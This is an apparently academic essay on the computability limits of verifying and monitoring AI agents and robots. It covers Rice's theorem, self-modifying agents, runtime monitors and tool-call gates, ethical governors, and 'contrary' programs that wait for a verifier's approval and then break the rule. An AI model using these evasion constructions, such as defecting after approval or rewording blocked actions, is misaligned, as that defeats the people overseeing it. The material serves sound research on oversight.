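Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that for a non-trivial regular rule, the set of compliant robots is not even recognisable. They do not write out the argument, but it is the same as for the earlier robot. The construction reduces never halting to compliance, and never halting is not recognisable.

The builder has to use the correct column of the table, which depends on whether idle robots keep the rule. The proof gives no general way to find this out. But for any one rule the answer is fixed, so one of the two translations works even if nobody knows which.

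For ordinary programs, compliance can be recognisable if the silent program breaks the rule, as it does when the rule requires a program to print "done". Regularity excludes such rules for robots, because no finite amount of activity can permanently satisfy a regular rule. Violations of a regular rule may still be recognisable, as they are for the kitchen rule.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

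The robots in these proofs never change their programs. For an agent that writes new versions of itself, we must also ask whether the next version will keep a rule that the current one keeps. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reduces a form of this question to Rice's theorem.

The paper returns to ordinary programs and represents self-modification as a computable procedure that takes the text of any program and always produces the text of its successor. The theorem assumes that:

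- programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike;
- the silent program breaks the rule, and so does its successor;
- at least one program that keeps the rule has a successor that breaks it.

A program is steady if it and its successor either both keep the rule or both break it. Steadiness is a behavioural property because programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike. The silent program is steady, but a program that keeps the rule is not steady if its successor breaks it. Steadiness is therefore non-trivial, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which programs are steady.

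The assumption about the silent program excludes prohibitions, but the same proof works if the silent program and its successor both keep the rule. The assumption that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike is harder to drop. A real agent edits the text of its code, so it may well edit two differently written programs differently even if they behave alike. Steadiness is then no longer a behavioural property, so this proof does not apply, although the question may still be undecidable for other reasons.

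Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a currently safe program will be safe. This does not follow from the theorem, which also covers programs that are unsafe to begin with. In one of the paper's examples, the rule is that a program must answer every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. The next version always breaks the rule, so an algorithm that always prints "no" is correct for every program that currently keeps it.

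The claim is true for some other modifications. Suppose the rule is that a program must output 0 on input 0, and the new version's output on input 0 is whatever the old version would have output on input 1. Suppose also that the old version outputs 0 immediately on input 0, but on input 1 it simulates M first and then outputs 0. The old version follows the rule, but the new version follows it exactly when M halts, so knowing that the old version is safe doesn't help determine whether the new one is.

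### Whether only unchanging systems can be certified

The paper's wider conclusion is that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which Gumbau Mezquita identifies with narrow AI rather than AGI. But a system that keeps changing can still be certifiable if there are limits on how it changes. For example, an agent might be able to rewrite anything except a small filter that every action must pass through and that blocks the forbidden act. No version of the agent could then perform that act, even if each version computed something new. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the agent can choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but notes that such an agent would lose capacity for self-improvement.

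Another approach allows any kind of change but requires a proof for each one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) analyse such designs as a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all genuine improvements and nothing else, a result they acknowledge is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. If its proof system is sound, a gate that accepts only updates with a checkable proof never accepts a bad one, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

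The same design can preserve a safety rule. If the original version follows the rule and the gate requires a proof that each successor will follow it too, then every later version follows it. This holds as long as no update can bypass the gate or weaken its standard of proof.

Checking each update with a time-limited test gives no such assurance. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates, involving nothing adversarial or undecidable, in which the test score rises at every step while the agent gets worse. In an example with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but takes longer than the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and give up on another. After five updates, it scores 5 but solves only five tasks.

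*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working system with a fixed checker. A theorem-proving agent rewrites its own tools and methods from one generation to the next, but it cannot alter the trusted program that runs it. That program checks every proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, and this check alone determines whether a theorem counts as solved. If the checker is sound, the agent cannot get credit for a faulty proof, however much it changes. The guarantee covers which proofs the system accepts, but not the agent's other behaviour.

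The example also bears on Gumbau Mezquita's argument that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that an adequate supervisor must itself be a general, self-modifying system, which would need its own supervisor. A proof checker can be much simpler than the agent that finds the proofs, and it doesn't have to change when the agent does. The regress remains a problem for supervisors that must judge arbitrary behaviour without being given a proof.

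A system that never changes is not necessarily narrow or safe either. Turing's universal machine has a fixed table of instructions, yet it can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem is about programs that never change. Once such a program has been certified, the certificate stays valid, but the theorem rules out a method that could decide every case.

### Rules about text and trivial rules

Rice's theorem does not cover rules about the text of a program, because two programs can behave alike but be written differently. Anyone can read a program and determine whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines or contains an instruction to open a network connection. Such rules can also control behaviour. If a language has only one instruction that opens a connection, a program without that instruction will never open one. But a program may contain the instruction on a line that it never reaches, and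 no algorithm can identify all such programs. A ban on the instruction is therefore easy to enforce but rejects some harmless programs.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to rules about the speed of ordinary programs. A fast squaring program and a slow one compute the same function, so they count as behaving alike under the theorem. "Answers input 5 within 1,000 steps" may be true of one and false of the other, so it is not a behavioural property in this sense. It can be checked by running the program on input 5 for 1,000 steps.

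Trivial rules need no inspection, since the answer is the same for every program. Whether a rule is trivial can depend on the machine that runs the programs. In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, if a program jams mid-cycle, the robot outputs nil and moves on to the next cycle. Every valid program therefore responds in every cycle, so a rule requiring a response in every cycle is trivial. An engineer could likewise make the vacuum cleaner's rule trivial by fitting a barrier across the kitchen doorway that it cannot cross. No program could then drive it out, so a verifier could approve every program without reading it.

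## What a monitor can and cannot establish from a running agent

A barrier across the kitchen doorway keeps a robot vacuum cleaner in the kitchen without anyone having to work out what its program will do. A software monitor can do the same by blocking motor commands one at a time. This may seem to contradict van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's conclusion that guarantees about the legal or ethical behaviour of robots are in general "not verifiable at runtime by any means".

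There is no contradiction, because their conclusion is only about deciding whether an arbitrary robot will keep the rule in every situation it could meet. An observer may still be able to decide this for many particular robots. A monitor that only reports what has already happened, or only stops single actions, does not have to decide it.

### Four tasks for a monitor

"Monitoring" can mean four different tasks: detecting a violation that has occurred, blocking the next action if it would break the rule, predicting a later violation, or certifying that no violation will ever occur.

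The kitchen vacuum simulates 100 steps of a machine M in each cycle and may drive out of the kitchen once M has halted. A monitor has the vacuum's program, tracks its position, and receives each motor command before the motors do. After 1,000 cycles, the vacuum is still in the kitchen, and M has not halted in 100,000 steps.

| Task | Verdict on the vacuum after 1,000 cycles | Can one method do this for every agent under a prohibition? |
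|---|---|---|
| Detect a past violation | It has not left the kitchen | Yes, if the monitor can observe the forbidden act |
| Block the next action | No need in cycle 1,001; in any later cycle, the monitor can withhold a command to cross the doorway | Yes, if the monitor can recognise the act and stop it in time |
| Predict a violation | It cannot leave in cycle 1,001; after that, it depends on whether M has halted | For a set number of cycles, yes; with no limit, a method can confirm every possible violation but not every absence of one |
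| Certify the whole future | No verdict, unless somebody proves that M never halts | No |

The monitor can detect or block a violation without knowing whether M halts. To detect one, it compares the vacuum's position with the doorway. To block one, it also needs the command that the vacuum is about to carry out. Both checks would be the same if the vacuum's program contained no simulator.

The monitor does have to examine M to make predictions. To find out whether the vacuum could leave by cycle 1,050, it can simulate M for another 4,900 steps. If M still has not halted, the vacuum will stay in the kitchen at least until then. If M has halted and the vacuum reaches the tape, it will drive out, but the furniture also affects whether it reaches the tape.

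A monitor can also simulate steps far beyond those the vacuum has reached. For example, the five-state machine would keep the vacuum compliant for about thirteen hours, but an ordinary computer can simulate the machine's whole run in about a second. The monitor could then warn of the switch almost thirteen hours early. But no matter how fast the computer is, the lack of a warning never proves that the vacuum is safe.

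Watching the vacuum for longer does not help certify it either. If somebody studies M and proves that it never halts, the certificate comes from that proof and not from the vacuum's good record.

The favourable entries in the table hold only for prohibitions. Suppose the monitor watches a help-desk agent that must eventually answer every request but answers nobody until M halts. If M is still running after 1,000 cycles, the monitor cannot report a violation, because the agent may still answer. The monitor also has no action to block, because the fault would be a failure to act.

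### What one run can show

Many monitors have only the record of a run and not the agent's program. Such a monitor can give one of three verdicts on whether the run keeps a rule. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run would keep the rule, "false" if none would, and "inconclusive" if only some would.

For the rule that the vacuum must stay in the kitchen, the monitor's verdict is inconclusive until the vacuum leaves, and false from then on. The verdict is never true, because a vacuum that has stayed in the kitchen so far could still leave. For the rule "send a report at least once", the verdict is inconclusive until the agent sends a report, and true from then on. For the rule that the agent must answer every request, the verdict is always inconclusive, because after any finite record the agent could still answer every request or could ignore the next one.

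These differences follow from the exact definitions of safety and liveness, which go back to Leslie Lamport and to a 1985 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. In these definitions, a run is an endless sequence of events, and a rule is the set of runs that obey it. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that obeys the rule. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that obeys the rule.

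Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property. The safety part is "never reach a hopeless beginning", meaning one after which the rule can no longer be kept. The liveness part is "keep the rule, unless the run has had a hopeless beginning". A run keeps the original rule exactly when it satisfies both parts. A monitor can expose violations of the safety part only.

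A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. The rule that a vacuum must never leave the kitchen is monitorable, but the rule that an agent must answer every request is not. Even a monitorable rule may never get a verdict of true or false. If the vacuum never leaves the kitchen, the verdict stays "inconclusive" for as long as the vacuum runs.

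A monitor that also has the agent's program can sometimes do better, because it can rule out continuations the program would never produce. If the simulated machine is the one that alternates 0 and 1, the monitor can change its verdict from "inconclusive" to "true". But no algorithm can eventually do this for every compliant vacuum without also doing it for one that might leave, because compliance is not recognisable.

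### What a finite record can show about a program

In his asymmetry theorem, Pérez-Acle compares three rules for whole programs by whether a method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. A method can confirm one of these for a prohibition, but neither for the other two rules.

| Rule | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
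| Never open the safe | Yes, by running the program until it opens the safe | No: a program may open the safe once M halts |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No: a program may publish 0 at once if the secret is 0, but only after M halts if it is 1 | No: a program may publish the secret once M halts |
| Answer every request, with no deadline | No: a program may answer nobody until M halts | No: a program may answer request n only if M has not halted within n steps |

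Each "no" comes from a reduction: the program in the cell belongs to the category in question exactly when M never halts.

The two lower rules, the duty to answer and the confidentiality rule, are harder to decide than the prohibition. Suppose an algorithm could use a device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. It could decide the prohibition with one question, whether a search for the moment when the program opens the safe ever ends. For the duty to answer, it would have to ask about each of infinitely many requests. Pérez-Acle proves that no other way of using the device avoids this, so the algorithm could not decide either of the two lower rules.

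Pérez-Acle's result that a category is recognisable exactly when a machine can list finite records that settle membership also yields two tests. A category that fails either of them is not recognisable:

- If a program belongs to the category, so does any program that visibly does all the same things and then something more.
- Every program in the category visibly does everything that some member with only a finite amount of visible behaviour does.

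Compliance with "never open the safe" fails the test about doing more. A program that does nothing complies, but it would violate the rule if it also opened the safe. Leaking a secret fails the same test. A program that publishes 1 when the secret is 1, and nothing otherwise, reveals the secret. If it also published 1 when the secret is 0, it would do more but leak nothing. Compliance with the duty to answer every request fails the test about finite behaviour, because no finite number of answers fulfils that duty.

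Both tests rely on programs that switch behaviour. Suppose program p belongs to a category, and program q does everything p does and more but does not belong. We can write a program that behaves like p while it simulates M out of sight. If M halts, the program switches to q and skips what it has already done. An observer sees exactly p's behaviour if M never halts and exactly q's if M halts, so the program belongs to the category only if M never halts.

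For the test about finite behaviour, suppose that p belongs but no program showing only a finite part of p's behaviour does. The new program copies p until M halts and then falls silent. On input number n, it stays silent throughout if M halts within n steps, so its total visible behaviour is finite if M ever halts. Again, the new program belongs only if M never halts.

A method that approves only safe programs misses infinitely many safe ones. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the method as a list, and it would then approve exactly the safe programs, which no method can do. Adding the missed programs one at a time will therefore never complete the method.

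Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules that, when they need evidence of compliance, they should require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Once the program has done this, nothing it does later can undo its compliance. The advice is sound for such requirements, but prohibitions are still needed, because a vacuum that reports its position before it first moves may still leave the kitchen.

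### Enforcing a rule by stopping the run

A monitor can control a program without classifying it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can observe only the events so far and its only possible action is to end the run when the next step would break the rule.

Such a monitor has to judge each run without reference to other runs. It cannot accept a forbidden beginning on the chance that later steps will make the run acceptable, because the run might end there. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite time. Schneider shows that only safety properties meet these requirements.

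One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it ends the run if the program is about to send a message.

In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stay idle.

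A monitor cannot establish from a single run alone that an agent has kept a secret. If the agent publishes a 0, whether this reveals the secret depends on what the agent would have published had the secret been different, which the run does not show. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as banning messages after the agent reads a file, but this also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

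This kind of monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, as are other rules with a deadline, but stopping the program does not prevent a violation because the seconds keep passing. Similarly, a monitor cannot make a help desk answer on time by blocking its actions. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does prevent a violation.

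*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. These checks can enforce exactly the decidable rules, such as "halt within 100 steps". A monitor can enforce all of these except the rule that no program satisfies, because it can carry out the check when the program loads. It can also enforce some undecidable rules, such as "never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer". No algorithm can decide in advance which programs obey this rule, but a monitor can stop a program that is about to write there.

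A monitor can do more than a check made in advance, but it usually slows the program down, and it may stop a task halfway and leave somebody to undo the part already done. The advance check finds the problem before any work begins.

The theory also has to limit what a monitor can compute. In the model that Hamlen and colleagues use, the monitor has the program's text from the start. Without this limit, it could use the text to reject at once every program that will never halt, and so enforce the rule that programs must halt. To exclude such monitors, the computer scientist Mahesh Viswanathan added the condition that an algorithm must be able to decide whether to reject any given finite record. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, in their model, the rules that meet all the conditions, including this one, are exactly those whose violations are recognisable. This is the favourable entry for prohibitions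 in the table of three rules.

But a monitor cannot always prevent a violation that it can recognise. Hamlen and colleagues found that some rules meet all the conditions even though no monitor can enforce them. Suppose an agent may send programs to a computer outside the monitor's control, but must never send one that would delete a protected file. The monitor can keep a copy of every program and run the copies for longer and longer, which will eventually expose each bad one, but only after the agent has sent it. To block every bad program and let every good one through, the monitor would have to decide at the moment of sending whether an arbitrary program ever deletes the file, which no algorithm can do.

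### A gate in front of an agent's tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents that act through tools, for example by sending email or moving money. A program called a gate receives each tool call before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. The timing matters because a sent email can't be taken back.

Ray sets two requirements for a gate. The actions that take effect must never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. If the agent's proposals would keep the rule, the gate must let all of them through unchanged. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked everything would count as a success.

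Ray proves that a computable gate can meet both requirements exactly when three conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- At least one run keeps the rule.
- An algorithm can tell, for every finite sequence of actions, whether it has already broken the rule.

The last condition excludes the ban on sending out programs that delete the protected file. The ban is a safety property, because a violation occurs at the moment of sending, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether sending it violates the ban.

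One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on payments to each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any payment that would take the total over the limit. Another example is the rule that an assistant must send nothing after the user withdraws permission. To enforce it, the gate only has to store whether the user has withdrawn permission. Neither gate needs any information about how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent contains a switching program and starts to propose forbidden payments after a year, the gate blocks them just as it would have on the first day.

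A gate cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It has to allow the payment, because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the gate has no later action to block. Ray notes that a system can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but this works only if the payment can wait. Letting the gate replace actions as well as block them does not let it enforce more rules.

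The theorem assumes that the gate can correctly determine the facts its rule depends on. This is reasonable for a rule that limits the size of a payment, but less so for one against emailing personal information to people not on an approved list, because the gate usually has to rely on an imperfect classifier to detect personal information. It will then miss some violations or block some harmless emails, and usually both.

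Ray shows that the information a monitor has about an email sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked emails for each rate of missed violations. Combining more rules or classifiers that use the same information cannot lower this minimum, but better information may.

This result holds for a fixed stream of proposals, but blocking can change what an agent proposes next. For example, an agent may reword a blocked email and try again. Estimates of how well the gate will work may therefore be wrong if they are based on recordings of an agent running without it, even if the recordings contain many emails.

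### Where blocking breaks down

To block a forbidden act, a monitor must observe it before it takes effect, recognise it as forbidden, and be able to stop it. Any of these can fail for reasons unrelated to the halting problem.

A monitor observes only what passes through it. The rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep inside the system. The monitor must also be out of the program's reach, since a program that can alter the monitor's record can erase the evidence that it read the file. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about when people are justified in relying on AI systems, applies the same point to the gateways through which many AI tools communicate. A gateway can enforce a check only on calls it can block, and only if it has the information the check requires.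 If it receives a file's number but not its contents, it cannot check the contents, however much computing power it has.

Recognising a forbidden act can also require a search that never ends. The same paper considers safeguards that must check that the opposite of a given conclusion does not follow from a body of rules and facts. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if the opposite does follow, but may run forever if it does not, and the safeguard cannot delay an action indefinitely.

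A monitor can easily stop an email before it is sent, but stopping a moving machine in time is harder. In Ray's theorem, a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so blocking is always safe. But for a car on a motorway or a drone in the air, doing nothing also has effects. A vacuum that has started to roll down a ramp towards the doorway may be impossible to stop at the tape. The monitor then has to block the earlier action that starts the roll, which requires a reliable model of how the vacuum moves.

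A monitor faces the halting problem again when the action it must judge is running a program. Suppose a software agent asks to run a script that it has written. If the monitor must predict whether the script will ever delete a protected file, it faces the same problem as a verifier of whole programs. It can avoid making this prediction by letting the script run under supervision and blocking any attempt to delete the file. Pérez-Acle points out that such a monitor changes what the program does instead of classifying the original program, so it does not contradict the theorems. The monitor cannot block the deletion this way if the agent sends the script to a computer that the monitor does not control.

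Some rules can be enforced even though no monitor can check them. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder that contains a secret file. A program may list the folder's contents, but it must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this by watching for violations, since it would have to compare the program's behaviour with what the program would have done without the file.

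Yet the administrators can enforce the policy without determining whether the program would react to the secret file. They can modify the program so that every listing it receives omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and leaves its behaviour unchanged if it would have ignored the file anyway.

### Whether the theorems rule out ethical governors

An ethical governor is a component that checks a robot's intended actions against ethical rules while the robot operates and prevents the ones that break them. Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described one in 2009 for limiting the lethal actions of an autonomous system. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that their results rule out the existence of such governors.

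Their version of Rice's theorem does not imply this, because it is about deciding whether a robot's program always keeps a rule, and a governor does not have to decide that. A governor for the kitchen rule withholds any command that would take the vacuum through the doorway, so any vacuum connected to it stays in the kitchen, even one with a switching program. The governor works even though no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever have to intervene.

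Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove a theorem about a verifier that tests a robot for a finite time, gives a final verdict and stops. The robot in that proof can wait until the verifier has finished before it misbehaves. A governor checks every command in the same way throughout the robot's working life, so a robot gains nothing by waiting.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the term. In their earlier paper, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use "ethical governor" for an effective means of verifying that the interactions of given robots are always ethical. A governor in that sense is a verifier, and their theorems do apply to it. The device that Arkin and colleagues proposed is meant to restrain a robot, which is a different job. (The earlier paper also has a theorem about judging a single interaction, but its robot consults the verifier and does the opposite, so that argument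 needs separate treatment.)

There are better reasons to doubt that a governor could make a robot ethical. A machine may be able to recognise acts that break rules such as "do not cross this line" or "do not fire at a marked hospital". It could not recognise unjustified harm as reliably, because whether harm is unjustified depends on an act's consequences and on judgements that people disagree about. A governor enforcing a rule against such harm would have to rely on a fallible classifier, like the gate that looks for personal information, and would make the same two kinds of mistake.

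A governor that only blocks actions cannot enforce a duty to help. If a robot does nothing while a swimmer drowns, the governor has no action to block. A governor that could take over the controls might carry out the rescue, but it would need to recognise the emergency and plan a response. It would then be doing much of the robot's work, and its own program would need checking too.

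## Agents that consult their verifier and do the opposite

A switching program is hard to judge because it contains an arbitrary machine M. Another kind of program is hard to judge because it contains its own verifier. Suppose a verifier V reads the text of any agent and always outputs either "complies" or "breaks the rule". If agents can run V, somebody can write this one:

```
run V on this program's own text
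if the output is "complies":         perform the forbidden act
if the output is "breaks the rule":  do nothing from then on
```

A contrary program runs the verifier V on its own text and does the opposite of what V predicts. If V outputs "complies", the program breaks the rule. If V outputs "breaks the rule", the program never acts and so complies. V is wrong in both cases. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can be written to use its own text as data in this way.

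The program q in the halting proof also consults a decider and does the opposite of what it predicts. Proofs with switching programs use this construction to show that halting is undecidable, then extend the result to agents by a reduction. A contrary program applies the construction directly to the verifier. The program doesn't simulate M, so it needs only slightly more memory and time than V, but it works only if the agent can find out V's verdict.

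### Two robots with the same program

Theorem 2 of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann is about a single action, one robot sending a message to another. Before the robot sends it, an observer wants to know whether the message will comply with a rule P. The observer consults a module, which may be a program or an oracle (a black box that gives correct answers by unspecified means). The module receives both robots' programs and the receiving robot's state and situation. It must always answer yes or no in finite time.

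Suppose a warehouse robot is waiting at a junction. The left aisle is empty, and somebody is working in the right aisle. The rule forbids directing a robot towards a person, so the message "go left" obeys it and "go right" breaks it. The theorem needs at least one situation with such a choice. In that situation, the message may depend only on the waiting robot's program, state and situation, not on the sender's own sensors or memory.

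Take any working robot and change what it does at this junction. Call the new program A:

```
when about to send a message to a robot B at the junction:
    if B's program is longer than this robot's program:
        send what the original program would have sent
    otherwise:
        ask the module: if a robot with B's program sent
            a message to this B, would the message keep P?
        if yes:  send "go right"
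        if no:   send "go left"
```

When a robot with program A meets another robot with program A at the junction, the observer asks the module whether the first robot's message will keep P. The first robot asks the same question, because the robot in front of it has the same program. A deterministic module must give both of them the same output. If the output is yes, the first robot sends "go right", which breaks P. If the output is no, it sends "go left", which keeps P. Either way, the module is wrong about this pair of robots.

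The sender doesn't need a copy of its own text, since it reads the program of the robot it meets. The length test ensures the sender never has to store a program longer than its own. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also require the module to be feasible, which means the size of its inputs limits the time and memory it uses. Program A can then run on a robot with limited memory. A corollary drops the feasibility requirement for robots with unlimited memory.

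Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest that ethical rules could avoid the problem if they left no room for differing opinions, as the rules of chess do. This doesn't follow from their definitions, because a robot playing chess can still propose either a legal move or an illegal one, and the proof needs only that choice.

The theorem doesn't affect an ethical governor that checks each message after the robot has composed it, because the governor doesn't need to predict what the robot will do. It blocks "go right" and allows "go left", regardless of how the robot chose between them.

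### A robot that waits for its verdict

In the 2022 paper by Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, the verifier reads the robot's program and also tests the robot in rounds. In each round, it chooses what the sensors report and observes the robot's response. After finitely many rounds, it stops and outputs yes or no on whether the robot always keeps P. The robot can follow the verifier's progress and learns the verdict.

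The proof reuses the delay and the cut-off from the paper's version of Rice's theorem, but the agent now changes its behaviour when the verifier answers yes instead of when M halts. Under the kitchen rule, the vacuum cleaner idles until the verifier approves it, then starts a program that drives it out of the kitchen. The help-desk agent, which must answer every request, works properly until the verifier approves it and then idles forever.

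If the verdict is yes, the robot then breaks P, so the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is no, the robot keeps P in this run, but it might break P in another run where a different test ended in yes. To exclude this, the paper requires consistency, which means that a verifier that outputs no after one test must output no after every other test it could have chosen. The robot then never gets approval and always keeps P, so the verdict of no is wrong too.

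Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call this requirement "quite strong". It excludes a tester that outputs no only when it has seen a fault, because such a tester may miss the fault in a different test and output yes. But the requirement does not weaken the theorem. A robot either always keeps P or it doesn't, so a verifier that is right after every test is also consistent. A verifier that is inconsistent about this particular robot wrongly outputs yes after at least one test.

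The robot only has to remember one verdict. It doesn't need a simulator or a copy of the verifier, and the paper notes that the robots need not be capable of universal computation.

The proof depends on the robot learning the verdict. If the robot could tell only that the test had ended, it could misbehave after every test. That would defeat a tester that relies on behaviour alone, but a verifier that reads the program could correctly output "no". If the robot couldn't tell when the test had ended, it would have to guess, perhaps by waiting for 1,000 cycles, and a longer test could catch it.

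Hiding the verdict may be hard in practice. A manufacturer that sells only approved robots reveals the verdict by selling one, and a robot that can recognise a customer's kitchen could use the kitchen as its trigger.

### Eight checkers, each against its own contrary program

Pérez-Acle built and ran contrary programs, which obtain a checker's prediction of their behaviour and do the opposite. In the first demonstration, the checker has to determine whether a program will open a safe within T steps. A generator wrote one contrary program for each of eight checkers, and Pérez-Acle repeated the test for eight values of T, doubling from 8 to 1,024.

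| How the checker decides | Correct verdicts on its own contrary program |
|---|---|
| Simulates the program for all T steps | 8 of 8 |
| Simulates it for T/2 steps | 0 of 8 |
| Simulates it for √T steps | 0 of 8 |
| Searches the text for the forbidden instruction | 0 of 8 |
| Always permits | 0 of 8 |
| Always forbids | 0 of 8 |
| Flips a coin | 0 of 8 |
| Judges by the program's length | 0 of 8 |

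The checker that simulates T/2 steps reaches its verdict after T/2 + 1 steps. It permits the program because the program has done nothing yet, and the program then opens the safe at step T/2 + 3, still within the limit. The only successful checker takes T + 1 steps, so its verdict comes too late for the program to act on it. This illustrates a general lower bound on how long an always-correct checker must run.

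These programs were written to defeat particular checkers, so the zeros are not error rates for ordinary programs. The mistakes also differ in seriousness. The checker that always forbids rejects a harmless program that never opens the safe, while the checker that always permits lets a program open it.

### The compliant program that a sound checker misses

The eight checkers had to give a verdict, but Pérez-Acle also considers a checker that may leave a program undecided forever. It searches for evidence that the program is safe and tests each piece with a procedure called a rulebook. Each test ends, but the search may not. The rulebook is sound if it never accepts evidence that an unsafe program is safe.

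For any sound rulebook, the recursion theorem provides the following program:

```
for c = 0, 1, 2, and so on:
    if the rulebook accepts c as evidence that this program is safe:
        open the safe
```

If the rulebook accepted any c, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore accepts no c. The program searches forever and never opens the safe, so the program is safe, but the rulebook cannot certify it.

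The program consists of the rulebook's procedure and a fixed wrapper around it, so if the procedure is n bits long, the rulebook misses a safe program of n bits plus a constant. This is more specific than the earlier result that every such method misses infinitely many safe programs, because it shows how to write one and how long it is.

The result also holds for complying with or violating either the confidentiality rule or the duty to answer every request. In the proof for compliance with the duty, Pérez-Acle's program is meant to answer if its search finds no certificate, but an unlimited search that finds none never ends. This is easy to fix by having the program test only the first n pieces of evidence when it receives request number n.

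In the second demonstration, Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four sound certifiers. The certifiers approve a program under these conditions:

- The forbidden instruction does not appear in its text.
- Its text contains neither loops nor the forbidden instruction.
- It halts within 1,000 steps without performing the forbidden act.
- The forbidden instruction appears only in code that can never run.

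The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. No certifier approved the program written for it, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps. The soundness of the certifiers implies that they never will, which the run alone doesn't show.

### An AI system that may answer "don't know"

Anyone who knows that a rulebook is sound can therefore work out that its missed program is safe, although the rulebook cannot certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this gap into a theorem about AI systems that can abstain. They define three properties:

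- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people **trust** a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may be mistaken, and an accurate system may lack trust.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

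The theorem states that no system has all three. In the simplest version, a system A always finishes, and its task is to determine whether programs halt on every input. The program G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and otherwise stops. If A is accurate, it cannot output "halts" for G, because G would then loop, so G stops. People who trust A can give this short proof that G always halts, but A can't output that answer.

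The full version also covers systems that may run forever or use randomness. Instead of running A, its program takes as input a program P and a finite record of a run of A. If the record is of a genuine run in which A concludes that P always halts, the program runs P on this same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, the program always halts, because it runs P only when P always halts. But if A reached that conclusion about the program itself in some run, then the program, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to return an output different from its own.

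Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other behavioural properties, such as never entering a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. Retraining A to handle G produces a new system, for which a new G can be constructed.

The proof doesn't depend on any special human ability, although the term "human-level reasoning" makes the theorem sound like a limit on machines compared with people. The short proof assumes that A is accurate, and a second AI system with the same assumption could give it too. A could also prove that if A is accurate, G halts. But if A relied on its own accuracy to output "halts", G would loop and A would no longer be accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

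A checker that can abstain can therefore avoid every false verdict, but it still can't approve every compliant program. Moser and colleagues prove that a task that seems easier is also impossible. In this task, a search procedure receives a list of proposed updates and must return one real improvement if the list contains any. It doesn't have to classify the other updates, and it may read the code that generates the list.

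A procedure that selects updates from a list of programs fails when the first program is bad if the procedure selects it and good if it doesn't, and every other entry is the current program. If the procedure selects the first program, it has chosen a bad update. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

### Keeping the verdict from the agent

The impossibility in Theorem 2 applies only to modules that the robots can consult, although Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that no module, "algorithmic or otherwise", can do the job. Each cycle of a robot in their model ends, so a larger computer outside the warehouse could run the part of the sender's program that composes the message to find which message it produces. This computer would always be right, provided no robot could call it. If program A contained the same simulator, it would simulate a robot that simulates a robot,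 and so on without end. Its cycle would never finish, so A would not be a valid robot program.

Game theorists have met the same difficulty. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Ken Binmore's observation that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so if each player could predict the other, neither could settle on a side.

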